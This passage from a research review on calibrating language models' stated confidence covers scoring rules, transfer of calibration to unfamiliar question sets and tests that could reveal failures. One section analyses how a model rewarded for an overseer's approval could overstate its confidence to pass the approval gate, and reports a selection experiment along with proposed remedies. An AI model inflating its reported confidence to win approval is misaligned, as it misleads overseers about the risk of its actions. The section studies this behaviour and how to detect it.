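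An overseer who knows what approval is worth to the model can correct for overstatement by raising the threshold. To approve only actions with at least an 80% chance of success, the overseer should set the threshold at $0.8+\sqrt{b/k}$, which is 100% in the example. The model then reports 100% whenever an action's true chance of success is at least 80%, and otherwise reports the true chance. The overseer approves exactly the right actions, but a report of 100% now means only that the chance is at least 80%. Lovén and colleagues prove that such a threshold is optimal under the Brier score if approval is worth the same on every task, and that no rule whose probability of approval rises linearly with stated confidence does as well. If approval is worth more than 0.04 in the example, the overseer will approve some actions with less than an 80% chance of success even with a threshold of 100%.

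It is less certain that training would produce the dishonest report. If a model with a 70% chance of success reports 75% instead of 70%, it lowers its expected reward by 0.0025 and wins no extra approval, so a model that makes only small adjustments could stay honest. Reinforcement learning has to sample a report of 80% before it can reinforce one. This is probably weak protection, because language models tend to start out overconfident and state such numbers often. The protection disappears if the chance of approval rises smoothly with confidence, because even a tiny overstatement then raises the expected reward.

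### A test by selection

Lovén and colleagues tested their predictions with best-of-N selection, in which a model writes $N$ responses and a scoring formula picks one. The formula added an approval bonus to the Brier term, with $z$ again standing for the outcome:

$$-k(c-z)^2+b\cdot\mathbf 1\{c\ge t\}$$

The experiment used 100 arithmetic, factual and programming tasks. It tested every combination of six values of $N$ from 1 to 32, six values of $b/k$ from 0 to 4, three thresholds and five random seeds, for 540 configurations. All of them drew on the same pool of 16,000 responses from Qwen2.5-7B.

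"Hard tasks" in the table are those where the model's usual accuracy is below the threshold. The Brier scores are calculated from the published changes. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Comparison | Result | Cohen's $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, one response → best of 32, no bonus | 0.55 → 0.27 | 1.31 |
| Brier score, best of 32, no bonus → largest bonus | 0.27 → 0.39 | 1.10 |
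| Hard tasks with confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, threshold 0.7, one response → best of 32 with bonus | 19% → 66% | not given |
| Overstatement on hard tasks compared with other tasks, threshold 0.7 | about 59 times as large | 5.35 |

Overstatement on hard tasks also tended to rise with the size of the bonus, and levelled off once $b/k$ reached 1. All five statistical tests led to the same conclusions with Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B, although the trend with bonus size was weaker in those two models.

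The largest effect size, for the difference between hard and other tasks, is the least informative. Lovén and colleagues found that this difference was just as clear when they picked responses at random ($d$ = 6.47), so it reflects the model's existing overconfidence on hard tasks and not the bonus. The other effects disappeared under random selection. The researchers also caution that the largest effect size is inflated because they calculated it from individual responses instead of task averages.

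Those other effects show that the formula favours inflated confidence among responses the model already writes. This is almost guaranteed, since a formula that rewards clearing a threshold will pick more responses that clear it. The experiment didn't change any model, and Lovén and colleagues leave training with PPO or DPO to future work. The formula also used information the model didn't have, namely which responses were correct, so selection could improve the Brier score. That is why the score was better than that of a single response even with the largest bonus.

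The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of small incentives to overstate confidence near the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, any bonus above 0.49 makes overstating worthwhile however unlikely success is, and four of the five nonzero bonuses were larger than that. Only three of the 100 tasks had a usual accuracy between 0.5 and 0.9. The confidence measure was an average of token probabilities, not a number the model wrote. Lovén and colleagues had tried stated confidence first, but 93% of the selected responses gave 100% and the rest gave 95%.

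The closest evidence from actual training is the earlier finding by Leng and colleagues that reward models which favour confident wording can make stated confidence less calibrated. But their reward did not include a proper scoring rule, which would have penalised overconfidence. A direct test would add a small approval bonus to a reward like RLCR's and check whether stated confidence clusters at the threshold.

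### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

The same conflict arises with human experts. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless the forecast chance of rain is above some threshold, in which case the town will rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Even if the mayor pays the forecaster by a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is just below the threshold gains by reporting one just above it.

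Boutilier's remedy is to reward the forecaster with the proper score minus whatever they gain from the mayor's decision. The gain and the deduction cancel, leaving only the proper score. This requires knowing the forecaster's stake, and small errors matter because the possible misreport again grows with the square root of the error. If the mayor's estimate of the stake is off by 0.01 and the Brier score has weight 1, the forecaster may still misreport by up to 10 percentage points.

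A developer has an easier job than the mayor, because the developer sets the rewards. One option is to use separate rewards, as DCPO does, so that the reward for approval is never applied to the confidence tokens. Lovén and colleagues propose a stricter separation, in which one model acts and a second model, trained only for accuracy, states the confidence. Approval doesn't affect the second model's reward, but that model must be able to estimate the first model's chance of success. If its estimates are slightly noisy, the number of wrongly approved actions grows in proportion to the noise, while the Brier score worsens only in proportion to the square of the noise. The system could therefore approve more wrong actions than a good Brier score would suggest.

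The other proposal is for the overseer to commit to the rules in advance. The model reports its confidence honestly, and a trusted human or stronger model takes over the tasks that the gate blocks. This keeps the work useful, but it assumes that something enforces honest reporting, so it doesn't remove the incentive to overstate confidence.

### When the decision hides the outcome

A forecaster can have a reason to lie even with no personal stake in the decision, as Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a company choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecast gives solar a two-in-three chance of making a profit and wind a two-in-five chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one in three. The company pays for improvements to the forecast,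 but only for the project it chooses, since nobody sees how the other would have turned out.

If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind and the expert earns nothing, because the expert improved only the solar forecast. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance of success, the company chooses solar, the worse project, and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

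An approval gate can create this problem too, if nobody checks the actions it blocks. Suppose a model gets RLCR's reward for approved actions and nothing for the others. If it states 80%, its expected reward is

$$p^2-(0.8-p)^2=1.6p-0.64$$

This is positive whenever $p$ is above 40%, so the model should state 80% for any $p$ between 40% and 80%, even without a separate bonus for approval. With the Brier term alone, however, approved actions earn at most zero, so the model does best by stating a confidence below the threshold unless it is certain of success.

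The standard fix is to add some randomness to the choice. Chen and colleagues prove that a market of this kind can make honest forecasts the best reports, whatever the decision, only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The company then divides the score by the chance of the option it chose. If it picks the less promising project 5% of the time, it multiplies the score by 20 when it does, so on average each forecast counts as much as if the company had tried both projects. The chance can be as small as the company likes, as long as it isn't zero, but a smaller chance means larger and rarer payments. For an AI system, this would mean sometimes carrying out an action that the gate would normally block, perhaps in a test environment. This would fill in the missing outcomes, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to overstate confidence if approval itself is valuable to the system.

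Later papers propose ways to avoid acting on bad options. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) scores forecasts of related quantities that the company can observe whatever it decides, so it can always pick the best option. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), several forecasters compete for a fixed total score, so the decision maker can randomize over only some of the options. Another approach is to ask an expert only for the best action and a forecast for that action. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* studies which payments make the expert report these honestly.

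### When the forecast changes the outcome

A forecast can also affect whether the predicted event happens. A newspaper that predicts a bank run may help cause one. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call such a forecast honest if it equals the event's probability once the forecast is public.

Suppose a project has a 70% chance of success if the forecast is 70%, and each extra point of stated confidence attracts enough support to add a quarter of a point. The honest forecast is 70%, with an expected Brier loss of 0.21. A forecast of 80% raises the true chance to 72.5%, and its expected loss is only

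$$(0.8-0.725)^2+0.725\times0.275=0.205$$

The Brier loss is lowest when the forecast is 7.5 points too high. Overstating the forecast raises the loss, but it also makes the outcome more predictable, which lowers the loss by slightly more.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score fails in some case of this kind. With two possible outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, a special score can make the error arbitrarily small, but only by rewarding accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. No score can do this with three or more outcomes.

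Changing the training method can work even when changing the score does not. If training treats the outcomes of past forecasts as fixed and fits the next forecasts to them, the model is not rewarded for influencing events. In the example, a forecast of 80% leads to success 72.5% of the time, so the next forecast is 72.5%, and repeating this process brings the forecast down to 70%.

### Changing only the prompt

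*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind CalibSFT) tested whether ten models adjust their confidence when the payoff changes in the prompt rather than during training. For questions of varying difficulty, the prompt offered one point for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. The models' stated confidence and how often they abstained barely changed as the penalty varied from 0.1 to 100 points in the main comparison.

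A larger penalty for wrong answers should leave confidence unchanged, because it doesn't change the chance that an answer is right. But it should make the models abstain much more often, since a penalty of 100 makes it worth answering only above 99% confidence. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues also calculated how the models would have scored if a simple rule had decided whether to answer, using each model's stated confidence and the known penalty. These are scores for some of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, averaged over penalties of at least 10 and rescaled by penalty size. A model that never answered would score 0.

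| Model | Average stated confidence | Score, model decides | Score, rule decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.78 | −0.46 |

The rule helped every model, so the confidence contained information that the models weren't using. But no model reached zero even with the rule, because too many wrong answers came with very high confidence.

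In the SimpleQA test by Kalai and colleagues, by contrast, models abstained more often when the scoring rule favoured it. That test used larger models and questions whose answers were easier to look up, and it rewarded abstaining instead of penalising errors, so the two findings don't directly conflict.

Neither experiment contradicts the threshold result, because the prompts changed the stakes only after training and no approval depended on the stated confidence. The results do suggest that these models don't strategically adjust their stated confidence to the payoffs in a prompt, so any distortion is more likely to come from training. Letting an outside rule decide, as Wang and colleagues did in their calculation, avoids this problem as long as the model isn't trained on the results. If developers later reward the model for answers that pass the rule, it can earn that reward through the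 confidence it states.

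## Calibration on questions unlike the training data

Most of the results so far come from test questions that resemble the training questions. Suppose a model answers 70% of its training questions correctly and learns to state 70% confidence every time. If it still states 70% on new questions but gets only 40% of them right, its calibration error rises from 0 to 0.30 and its Brier score from 0.21 to 0.33. Stating 40% on the new questions would have given a Brier score of 0.24.

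Calibration therefore belongs to a model and a distribution of questions together. Let $p(x)$ be the chance that the model answers question $x$ correctly and $c(x)$ the confidence it states. On a distribution $D$, the accuracy of the answers given with confidence $c$ is

$$\Pr_D(z=1\mid c)=\mathbb{E}_D\big[p(x)\mid c(x)=c\big]$$

If $c(x)=p(x)$ for every question, the right-hand side equals $c$ for any $D$. A model that is calibrated only on average can lose its calibration when the mix of questions changes. If its 70% answers are an even mix of easy questions (90% right) and hard ones (50% right), as in the earlier example, a different mix can move their accuracy anywhere from 50% to 90%. Their accuracy could fall to 40% only if the new questions included a kind that was missing from the original mix, for which the training reward did nothing to set the model's confidence.

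Researchers knew that calibration can get worse on unfamiliar data before they trained language models to state their confidence. Ovadia and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested classifiers on data increasingly unlike the training data, such as images blurred more and more heavily. Calibration got worse as the shift grew, and good calibration on ordinary test data was a poor guide to calibration on shifted data. Rescaling a model's confidence using held-out data from the original distribution, a common fix, often failed under strong shift. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked best.

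### RLCR on six other question sets

The most detailed results for language models come from RLCR, the reward that adds a Brier term to correctness. Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA and tested it on six other question sets. The classifier in the table is a second model, trained to judge the answers of the model trained only for correctness.

| Question set | Accuracy after RLCR | ECE, base model | ECE, correctness only | ECE, classifier | ECE, RLCR |
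|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| GPQA | 42% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 | 45% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| TriviaQA | 61% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| GSM8K | 86% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Average | 56% | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

RLCR still has the lowest average calibration error, but that error is 0.21, seven times the 0.03 it had on HotpotQA. Correctness-only training reduced calibration error on HotpotQA but increased it on these questions.

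RLCR's calibration error is largest on the hardest and easiest sets, and it is mostly overconfidence on the hardest, SimpleQA, and mostly underconfidence on the easiest, CommonsenseQA. The model is right 12% of the time on SimpleQA, so underconfidence can account for at most 0.12 of the 0.34 error. On CommonsenseQA it is right 91% of the time, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of the 0.30 error. If all the error on each set is in one direction, average stated confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA. Confidence changed in the right direction but much less than accuracy did, as it did between the two maths sets in the CalibSFT experiments.

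RLCR's average ECE of 0.21 is only slightly better than the 0.23 that a model with the same accuracies would get by stating 50% confidence on every answer. Even that 0.23 is slightly better than the classifier's average ECE. That model's Brier score would be 0.25, worse than RLCR's 0.21, but a model that always stated its overall accuracy on the dataset would score about 0.17, better than RLCR.

RLCR tells right answers from wrong ones much better than a constant confidence would. Its AUROC was 0.69 on HotpotQA and averaged 0.68 on the other six sets, compared with 0.50 for correctness-only training and 0.58 for the classifier. So RLCR ranked answers almost as well on the new questions, but its overall level of confidence no longer matched its accuracy. The ranking is the more important of the two to keep, because a developer can correct the level with a modest number of labelled answers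 from the new distribution, but that correction can't separate right answers from wrong ones that get the same confidence.

A poorly calibrated model can also get a good calibration score by accident. The correctness-only model outputs confidence between 85% and 100% almost regardless of the question, which happens to roughly match its accuracy on CommonsenseQA. Damani and colleagues call the resulting ECE of 0.09 a spurious correlation. The model's AUROC on that dataset was 0.50, meaning its confidence was no better than chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

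"Beyond Binary Rewards" also tests whether the model's confidences are consistent with one another. It samples several answers to each question, averages the confidence in each distinct answer and adds up the averages. Only one answer can be right, so the sum shouldn't exceed 1. After RLCR training, the sum was close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar datasets. The model trained only for correctness did worse.

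RLCR had a smaller advantage when trained on maths. On five sets outside maths, its average ECE was 0.25, compared with 0.49 for correctness-only training and 0.27 for the better of two classifiers. Calibration isn't always worse on unfamiliar sets, since Qwen3-8B trained on HotpotQA had a lower ECE on the six unfamiliar sets (0.17) than on HotpotQA (0.23).

### Good in training, different elsewhere

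In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) compared several calibration rewards under the same conditions. They trained 7- and 30-billion-parameter models on maths problems with numerical answers, then tested them on more such problems and on GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

One of their comparison methods is very close to the imaginary model that always says 70%. It simplifies the confidence-first method from *Confidence Before Answering* by dropping the separate rewards for answer and confidence. The table shows the results for the 30-billion-parameter model. The last column is the average confidence that the accuracy and ECE imply if all the calibration error runs in one direction.

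| Question set | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (trained) | 82.8% | 0.023 | 0.51 | 80.5% |
| GPQA | 61.4% | 0.190 | 0.57 | 80.4% |
| TriviaQA | 62.1% | 0.183 | 0.50 | 80.4% |
| SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.756 | 0.49 | 80.5% |

The model seems to have given about 80% confidence on every question. The published Brier scores fit this too, since they match the scores that a constant 80% would get on all four sets. On maths, the model had the second-lowest calibration error of the seven models Finlay and colleagues compared.

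They explain how training gets stuck there. All responses to a question share the same target, so if the model states the same confidence in each one, they all earn the same calibration reward, and that reward doesn't change the model. Differences in correctness then dominate the update.

In their own method, CALIBER, the model states two confidences. It states the first before reasoning, with the group's success rate as the target, and the second after answering, with the correctness of that answer as the target. A warm-up stage trains only the first confidence, so that it varies before the other rewards are added. To test whether it matters which target goes with which confidence, they also trained a version with the targets swapped. The table shows ECE for the confidence stated after the answer.

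| Model and training | Maths (trained) | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, correctness only | 0.211 | 0.609 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
| 7B, RLCR | 0.092 | 0.149 | 0.161 | 0.546 |
| 7B, swapped targets | 0.024 | 0.123 | 0.128 | 0.529 |
| 7B, CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |
| 30B, correctness only | 0.162 | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
| 30B, RLCR | 0.029 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.437 |
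| 30B, swapped targets | 0.087 | 0.143 | 0.256 | 0.536 |
| 30B, CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

At 7 billion parameters, the swapped version and CALIBER are equally good on maths, so a developer who tested only on maths would have no reason to prefer either. On SimpleQA, the swapped version's error is 0.53 and CALIBER's is 0.30. That gap is far too large to be chance, since SimpleQA has 4,326 questions. The gap on GPQA might be chance, since GPQA has only 198.

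At this size, CALIBER's gain over RLCR comes almost entirely from stating confidence that is lower or closer to its accuracy. The two methods' AUROCs differ by less than 0.02 on each of the three unfamiliar sets, so CALIBER is no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. At 30 billion parameters, it improves on RLCR in both respects on GPQA and TriviaQA. All the trained models remain poorly calibrated on SimpleQA. They get about 5% of it right, so a model that always gave 5% as its confidence would beat every one of them on both ECE and Brier score.

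Finlay and colleagues suggest that training the model to give the first number teaches it to recognize a question's subject and difficulty before any particular answer interferes, but they haven't tested this directly. The swapped version isn't a perfect control at 30 billion parameters, because its first stage lasted 400 of the 500 training steps, while CALIBER's lasted only 100.

Part of the drop from maths to the other three sets comes from how the researchers chose the models. For each method, they kept the checkpoint with the best combination of ECE and AUROC on the maths test questions, then reported its results on those same questions. This makes the maths results look better than they would on new maths questions. The results on the other sets don't have this advantage because those sets weren't used to choose the checkpoints.

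### New subjects and harder questions

Questions can differ from the training data in subject or in difficulty, and one study separates the two. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) had models list the possible answers with probabilities that add up to 1. For open-ended questions, the list includes "None of the above". The highest probability serves as the confidence in the answer. They compared this method with asking for a single confidence number, both before and after training with the RLCR reward.

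For multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B was trained on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. It was tested on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, and on MedXpertQA, which is also medical but much harder.

| Test set | Accuracy | ECE, single number, before → after | ECE, distribution, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (trained) | 79% | 0.224 → 0.091 | 0.044 → 0.038 |
| MMLU-Pro (other subjects) | 71% | 0.243 → 0.174 | 0.091 → 0.052 |
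| MedXpertQA (harder) | 21% | 0.808 → 0.688 | 0.472 → 0.451 |

Calibration suffered little when the questions moved from medicine to law, history or engineering, but a great deal when they stayed in medicine and became harder. The breakdown of MMLU-Pro by subject supports this, since training on medical questions lowered the distribution method's Brier score by about 0.015 on the four subjects counted as medical and by about 0.018 on the other ten. Confidence in maths answers hardly changed, but it was already good.

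The format for reporting confidence mattered more than the training here. Before training, the model that wrote out a distribution over possible answers was better calibrated on all three sets than the trained model that wrote a single number. Listing alternatives forces the model to take some probability away from its top answer. However, on olympiad maths, where a model works towards one answer and has few alternatives to list, asking for a distribution reduced accuracy from 73% to 67% before training. Training raised it to 74%.

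For open-ended questions, they trained on HotpotQA without its supporting paragraphs and tested on MedCaseReasoning, a set of clinical diagnosis cases. They also did the reverse. Their figures show some gain in both directions, although they write that only the first worked. With the distribution method, training on HotpotQA reduced ECE on the medical cases from 0.340 to 0.156, about three quarters of the improvement from training on medical cases directly. Training on medical cases reduced ECE on HotpotQA from 0.322 to 0.244, about a quarter of the improvement from training on HotpotQA directly.

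Whether calibration transfers between these two sets depends on which one the model is trained on. Wang and colleagues think the different complexity of the reasoning may explain this asymmetry.

### Supervised fine-tuning on confidence

Reinforcement learning isn't the only way to train stated confidence. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1-mini and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They sampled each training question several times and measured how often the model gave its most common answer. They then looked up how often answers with that level of agreement were correct, and trained the model to state that figure. These are the results for GPT-4.1-mini after training on the first three sets together:

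| Test set | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (trained) | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K (trained) | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA (trained) | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LegalBench | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

ECE fell by more than 0.5 within the training domains and by only 0.03 on average outside them. This exaggerates the contrast, because ECE started much lower on the unfamiliar sets. Comparing the levels after training is fairer, and these were 0.04 to 0.08 on familiar sets and 0.18 to 0.20 on unfamiliar ones. Accuracy hardly changed, so it can't explain these results.

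AUROC rose on all three unfamiliar sets, even on TruthfulQA, where calibration got worse. RLCR showed the same split, and a control experiment suggests a reason. When Steyvers and colleagues skipped the look-up step and trained the model to state its raw level of agreement with itself, AUROC on the training domains stayed about the same, but ECE was 0.27 higher. The level of agreement ranks the answers, and a look-up table built from the training domains converts it into a probability. If 80% agreement means 70% accuracy on trivia but 50% on legal questions, a model trained on trivia can still rank its legal answers well while stating 70% confidence in answers that are right half the time.

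TruthfulQA, with its common misconceptions, is a natural place for this to fail.

Steyvers and colleagues also tested a second task, in which the model sees two questions and picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly. Training on either task didn't improve the other, even though a model that can rate single answers should be able to compare two questions by rating its answer to each and choosing the higher. Training on both together helped GPT-4.1-mini with both, and its ECE on the three unfamiliar sets fell to between 0.13 and 0.15. Joint training also improved the Llama model's ratings, but its comparisons were worse than after training on comparisons alone. The researchers conclude that the models learned a separate routine for each task rather than a single sense of their own uncertainty.

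A supervised stage can also show the opposite pattern, in which its lower overall confidence carries over to new questions but its better ranking doesn't. On general reasoning questions outside maths, the CalibSFT stage of Wang and colleagues reduced ECE from 0.47 to 0.25 without any reinforcement learning, but AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61, even though the same stage had raised AUROC on maths.

Token probabilities are better calibrated on new datasets after supervised fine-tuning than after correctness-only reinforcement learning (GRPO). Yaldiz and colleagues also tested their CommonsenseQA models on OpenBookQA, another multiple-choice set, and their content-moderation models on XSTest, another set of prompts to classify as safe or unsafe. Supervised fine-tuning gave the lower ECE on both sets at all three model sizes. Its ECE was 0.04 to 0.05 on OpenBookQA, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for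 GRPO, and 0.07 to 0.12 on XSTest, compared with 0.12 to 0.20.

These shifts are fairly small, since the task and the answer format stay the same. OpenBookQA is also easier than CommonsenseQA. The fine-tuned models were about ten points more accurate on it and had a lower ECE than on their training set, so their token probabilities must have risen along with their accuracy. On XSTest, ECE was higher than on the training set for all three model sizes, and it more than tripled for the smallest model.

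### Signals inside the model, and other languages

Reading confidence from a model's internal activations, rather than from the words it writes, does not ensure calibration on new questions. Damani and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts correctness from the last-layer activations of the correctness-only model, on HotpotQA. Its ECE was 0.10 there and 0.38 on the six other sets. On CommonsenseQA its ECE was 0.81 although 91% of the answers were right, so it must have given very low confidence to most of the correct answers. Its AUROC averaged 0.53, so it was also barely better than chance at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

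The token probability of the final answer was not trained as a measure of confidence, but its usefulness still depended on the questions. For the same model, its AUROC was 0.78 on GSM8K and 0.79 on MATH-500, but 0.42 on SimpleQA, where wrong answers tended to have higher probabilities than right ones. A developer who had tested this signal only on maths would have been misled about its reliability on factual questions.

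Agreement between sampled answers has the same weakness when a method predicts it from something that takes less compute. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) adjusts the confidence of trained models without needing correct answers, and tests the adjustment on different sets of questions from those used to fit it. A version based on token probabilities had a good ECE on familiar data, but when it was fitted on one set of maths problems and tested on another, it did worse than the raw token probabilities it was meant to improve. The proposed explanation is that the relation between token probability and agreement differs between datasets.

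A version with a learned first stage did better. When it moved between groups of languages on a multilingual set of maths problems, its calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities, and its Brier score was 0.14, compared with 0.17. Translating a maths problem doesn't change its content, so this is probably one of the milder shifts. The method is also a correction applied after training, and a model trained to state its confidence in English could behave differently in other languages.

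### Forecasting later events

Forecasting models face a natural distribution shift because they train on events that have already resolved and then predict later ones. Testing on later events also ensures that the model did not read the outcomes during pretraining.

Turtel and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on resolved prediction-market questions, using a Brier reward and GRPO without its division by the standard deviation. On later questions, the model forecast about as well as OpenAI's much larger o1 and was better calibrated. So calibration trained on past events can hold up for at least a while.

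The division can push forecasts toward 0% and 100% even without a distribution shift, as it did with GLM-4.5-Air. A developer who saw such extreme forecasts on new events might attribute them to changes in the world when the cause was an error in the algorithm.

Repeated training on the same events can have a similar effect, because a model can memorize the outcomes. Suppose seven of ten similar events happened. Forecasting 70% for each gives a Brier score of 0.21, and memorizing the outcomes gives 0. If the model then forecasts 100% for a random 70% of new events of the same kind and 0% for the rest, its expected score is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, twice as bad as forecasting 70% every time.

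Questions about later events also provide less evidence of calibration than their number suggests. A hundred questions about one election may all depend on the same swing in the vote. A forecaster can look well calibrated in a month when the swing matches its forecasts and badly calibrated the next month, without having become any worse.

### Does reinforcement learning transfer better?

Damani and colleagues propose three reasons why RLCR did better than a classifier on unfamiliar questions. First, the model writes out an analysis of its uncertainty before it states a number. Second, its accuracy changes during training, so it has to keep adjusting its confidence, which may make what it learns more robust. Third, the same model solves the problem and judges the answer, so the judgment can draw on whatever the model computed while solving the problem.

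The first reason has the best support. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE on the six unfamiliar sets from 0.21 to 0.26. That is slightly worse than the classifier's 0.24, so the analysis accounts for all of RLCR's advantage over the classifier in ECE. It accounts for much less of the advantage over correctness-only training, which had an ECE of 0.46, or 0.39 with an added analysis. The comparison is imperfect because the model always wrote an analysis during training, so skipping it is itself a small shift from the training conditions.

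Better analysis may improve calibration further. In the maths experiments, Damani and colleagues also trained a version that first imitated 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, none of which contained a confidence number. Its ECE outside maths was 0.18, compared with 0.25 for ordinary RLCR, but its accuracy was seven points lower. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy from 43.8% to 49.8%, but also raised ECE to 0.21, so roughly half of the apparent improvement in calibration remained.

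The evidence for the second reason is weaker. Supervised fine-tuning keeps its targets fixed while the model changes, a mismatch that *TMS* (2026) examines in general. This would matter for confidence if training changed the model's accuracy, because the targets would then be out of date. But accuracy hardly changed in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, and their models still lost much of their calibration on new question sets. The classifier was trained on answers from a finished model, so its targets weren't out of date either.

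The closest test applied a calibration reward only after accuracy training was over, and only to the analysis and the confidence. On unfamiliar sets, this method had an ECE of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.57, against 0.21 and 0.68 for RLCR. The difference is weak evidence for training accuracy and calibration together, because the method's AUROC was already only 0.53 on HotpotQA. It had not learned a useful ranking there, so it had little to transfer.

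The linear probe had direct access to the solving model's activations but transferred worse than the separate classifier, though a linear formula may be too simple to use the information in them. The failure to transfer between rating one answer and comparing two questions is harder to reconcile with shared representations, because the same model did both tasks in those experiments and could have reused a single internal estimate.

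A more general argument is that reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on correctness alone changes a model's predictions at relatively few tokens, while supervised fine-tuning changes them more broadly. Smaller changes could help a model keep its accuracy on other subjects. The argument is weaker for confidence, because the base model's stated confidence on unfamiliar questions was already poorly calibrated (an ECE of 0.40), so preserving it would help little.

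The choice between reinforcement learning and supervised training may matter less than these arguments imply. All the calibration methods that Finlay and colleagues compared used reinforcement learning with the same algorithm and data, yet at 7 billion parameters their ECE on GPQA ranged from 0.09 to 0.39. In the experiments with written distributions, Qwen3-4B trained with RLCR on HotpotQA had an ECE of 0.45 on medical cases when it stated one number and 0.16 when it wrote out the alternatives.

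## Held-out tests that could reveal the breakdown

A low ECE on familiar questions can hide most of the failures described so far. The 30-billion-parameter model that seemed to state about 80% confidence on every question had an ECE of only 0.023 on maths. In the coding agent example, overstating confidence to win approval gave an ECE of 0.02. To find such failures, a developer needs other measurements that use data or signals held out of training. "Published" in the table means that researchers have run the test on models whose training affected their confidence.

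| Failure | Test | Warning sign | Blind spot | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same confidence in every answer | AUROC and the split Brier score | ECE falls, AUROC doesn't rise | Confidence that reflects only the type of question | Yes |
| Giving up on hard questions | Accuracy and refusals by difficulty, against a correctness-only control | Losses and refusals concentrated on hard questions | Test sets without hopeless questions | Yes |
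| Confidence that ignores difficulty | Slope of mean confidence against accuracy across benchmarks | Slope well below 1 | Equal overconfidence everywhere | In part |
| Reward for confidence alone | Labelled accuracy plotted against the reward | Reward rises, accuracy falls | Lost calibration with stable accuracy | Yes |
| Extreme forecasts from GRPO's division | Brier score on later events, with and without the division | Brier score worsens, accuracy holds | Events that depend on one another | Yes |
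| Wrong overall level of confidence | Recalibration map fitted on one half, scored on the other | The map lowers the loss on the second half | Constant confidence at the right level | Only on other classifiers |
| Calibration that doesn't transfer | Whole domains kept out of training | Much higher ECE there than a control would explain | Domains nobody tested | Yes |
| Overstating to win approval | Accuracy just above the threshold | A cluster of answers there, with low accuracy | Overstatement spread over many levels | No |
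| Stated confidence that drifts from what the model computes | A second signal that training never rewarded | The two signals move apart | Errors that both signals share | In part |

### How many answers a test needs

Suppose a model states 70% confidence in a group of answers, and we want to know whether it gets 70% of them right. Even if its true accuracy is 70%, the observed accuracy of $n$ answers has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/n}$. A test at 5% significance raises a false alarm for one calibrated group in twenty, and a test with 80% power detects a real gap four times out of five. For a stated confidence $c$ and a gap $\Delta$, achieving both takes about

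$$n\approx(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{c(1-c)}{\Delta^2}\approx\frac{7.85\,c(1-c)}{\Delta^2}$$

| Stated confidence | 2-point gap | 5-point gap | 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,905 | 785 | 195 |
| 70% | 4,120 | 660 | 165 |
| 90% | 1,765 | 285 | 70 |

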